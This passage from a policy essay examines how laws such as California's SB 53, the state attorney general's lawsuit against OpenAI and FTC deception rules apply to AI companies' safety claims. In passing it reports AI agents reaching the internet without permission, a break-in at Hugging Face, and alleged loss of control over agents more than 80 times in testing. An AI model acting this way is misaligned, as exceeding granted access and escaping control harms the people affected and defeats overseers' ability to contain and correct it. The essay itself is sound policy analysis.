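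That definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face. It might not cover the first warning sign, in May, when an agent reached the internet without permission, because internet access alone compromises nobody's information. A state that wants to learn of problems before anyone is harmed would need a broader definition. OpenAI's request still counts in its favor, because the company's own recent conduct would have triggered the new duty.

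In September, AI companies also signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. Such an accord is a set of voluntary promises, so readers can check each one, as researchers did with the 2023 White House commitments.

### When a safety claim counts as deception

Governments can also use older laws that prohibit misleading the public, which apply to safety claims in any document. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on November 16.

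The state brought the case under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. The office calls these assurances misleading and says OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. Most of the disputed statements describe procedures, not test results.

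In the complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If true, this would change how the July incidents should be understood. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, so outsiders can't tell how serious most of them were or what counted as losing control.

The state's allegations don't entirely match OpenAI's account. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says a new internal alert led it to investigate. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over the internal records that would settle such a question, but SB 53's reporting rules don't require this.

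The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them.

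The FTC has already used this power against a company that vouched for others. In 2014 it charged TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals, with failing to carry out more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had told consumers it performed. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. The FTC only needed to show that TRUSTe had described checks that did not take place, not that the websites had poor privacy.

An AI company could be liable in the same way if it falsely said that it monitored every use of a tool. Some claims would be harder to challenge. A school choosing a chatbot may well rely on a statement that it resists jailbreaks, but it is less clear that customers choose a product because of how the company isolates its research models. Praise such as "our safest model" may also be too vague to prove false. Deception law therefore has the same weakness as SB 53, because a company can lower its legal risk under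 either by saying less.

CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena shows that officials have questions but doesn't establish that a claim was false, so it should hardly change a reader's confidence in either company's documents.

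The European Commission is at an earlier stage. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers tests of unreleased models. If they are right, the Act has a gap much like the one OpenAI asked California to close.

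### Should companies write their own rules?

Supporters of SB 53 call its approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check what the companies say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach. It argues that AI changes so fast that detailed rules written today could entrench ineffective methods, but waiting for certainty could leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that makes companies disclose evidence helps legislators write better rules later.

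Writing specific methods into law risks entrenching bad ones. OpenAI often changes its tests, and Anthropic has repeatedly redefined its threshold for automated research, so a legislature that had fixed either in 2025 might have had to rewrite the law within a year. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report, has called SB 53's lack of detailed prescriptions arguably a strength. Ball has since joined OpenAI. One of the report's co-authors has joined Anthropic, and another now works for the California office that receives the incident reports.

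So far California has trusted developers more than it has verified their claims. The legislature dropped the audits, and Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Legislators may also have little evidence to use for later laws. The state's first yearly summary of critical incidents is due from January 2027, and it need not mention the July break-ins, which fell outside the definition. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers covered, but not to the definition of a critical incident.

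Gallagher objects to letting companies write the rules they are penalized for breaking, because they will write rules that are easy to keep. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its legal framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to follow. Lauren Edelman found something similar in employment law, where judges came to accept employers' own compliance structures as evidence of fair treatment.

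An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Half of companies investigate every severe alert within 30 minutes. Without legal penalties for false claims, 60% of these companies say publicly that they do, and 40% of the others falsely say the same. A law then penalizes false claims, and lawyers advise even honest companies to promise less. Now only 40% of the companies that investigate in time and 10% of the others make the claim.

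| | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Companies making the claim | 50% | 25% |
| Likelihood ratio of the claim | 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5 | 0.40 ÷ 0.10 = 4 |
| Confidence that a company making it does what it says | 60% | 80% |

The law makes the promise more trustworthy but half as common. A legislature could keep the gain in trust and avoid the loss by requiring every company to state a response time of its own choosing. Companies could then no longer protect themselves by staying silent, though someone would still have to check their answers. Legislators would not have to choose the best safety method, which partly addresses the worry about fast-changing technology.

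Gallagher would go further and have someone other than the companies write the standards. She points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would set the required outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. No such institution exists for AI. It would need some protection from the pressures that made TRUSTe and Gujarat's auditors lenient, since private bodies competing for companies' business could try to win it by being lenient too.

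The federal government may remove state requirements before anyone has replaced them. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress followed the recommendation, the frameworks Anthropic and OpenAI wrote to comply with the law could become voluntary as well, and each company could then withdraw or change its framework without explanation.
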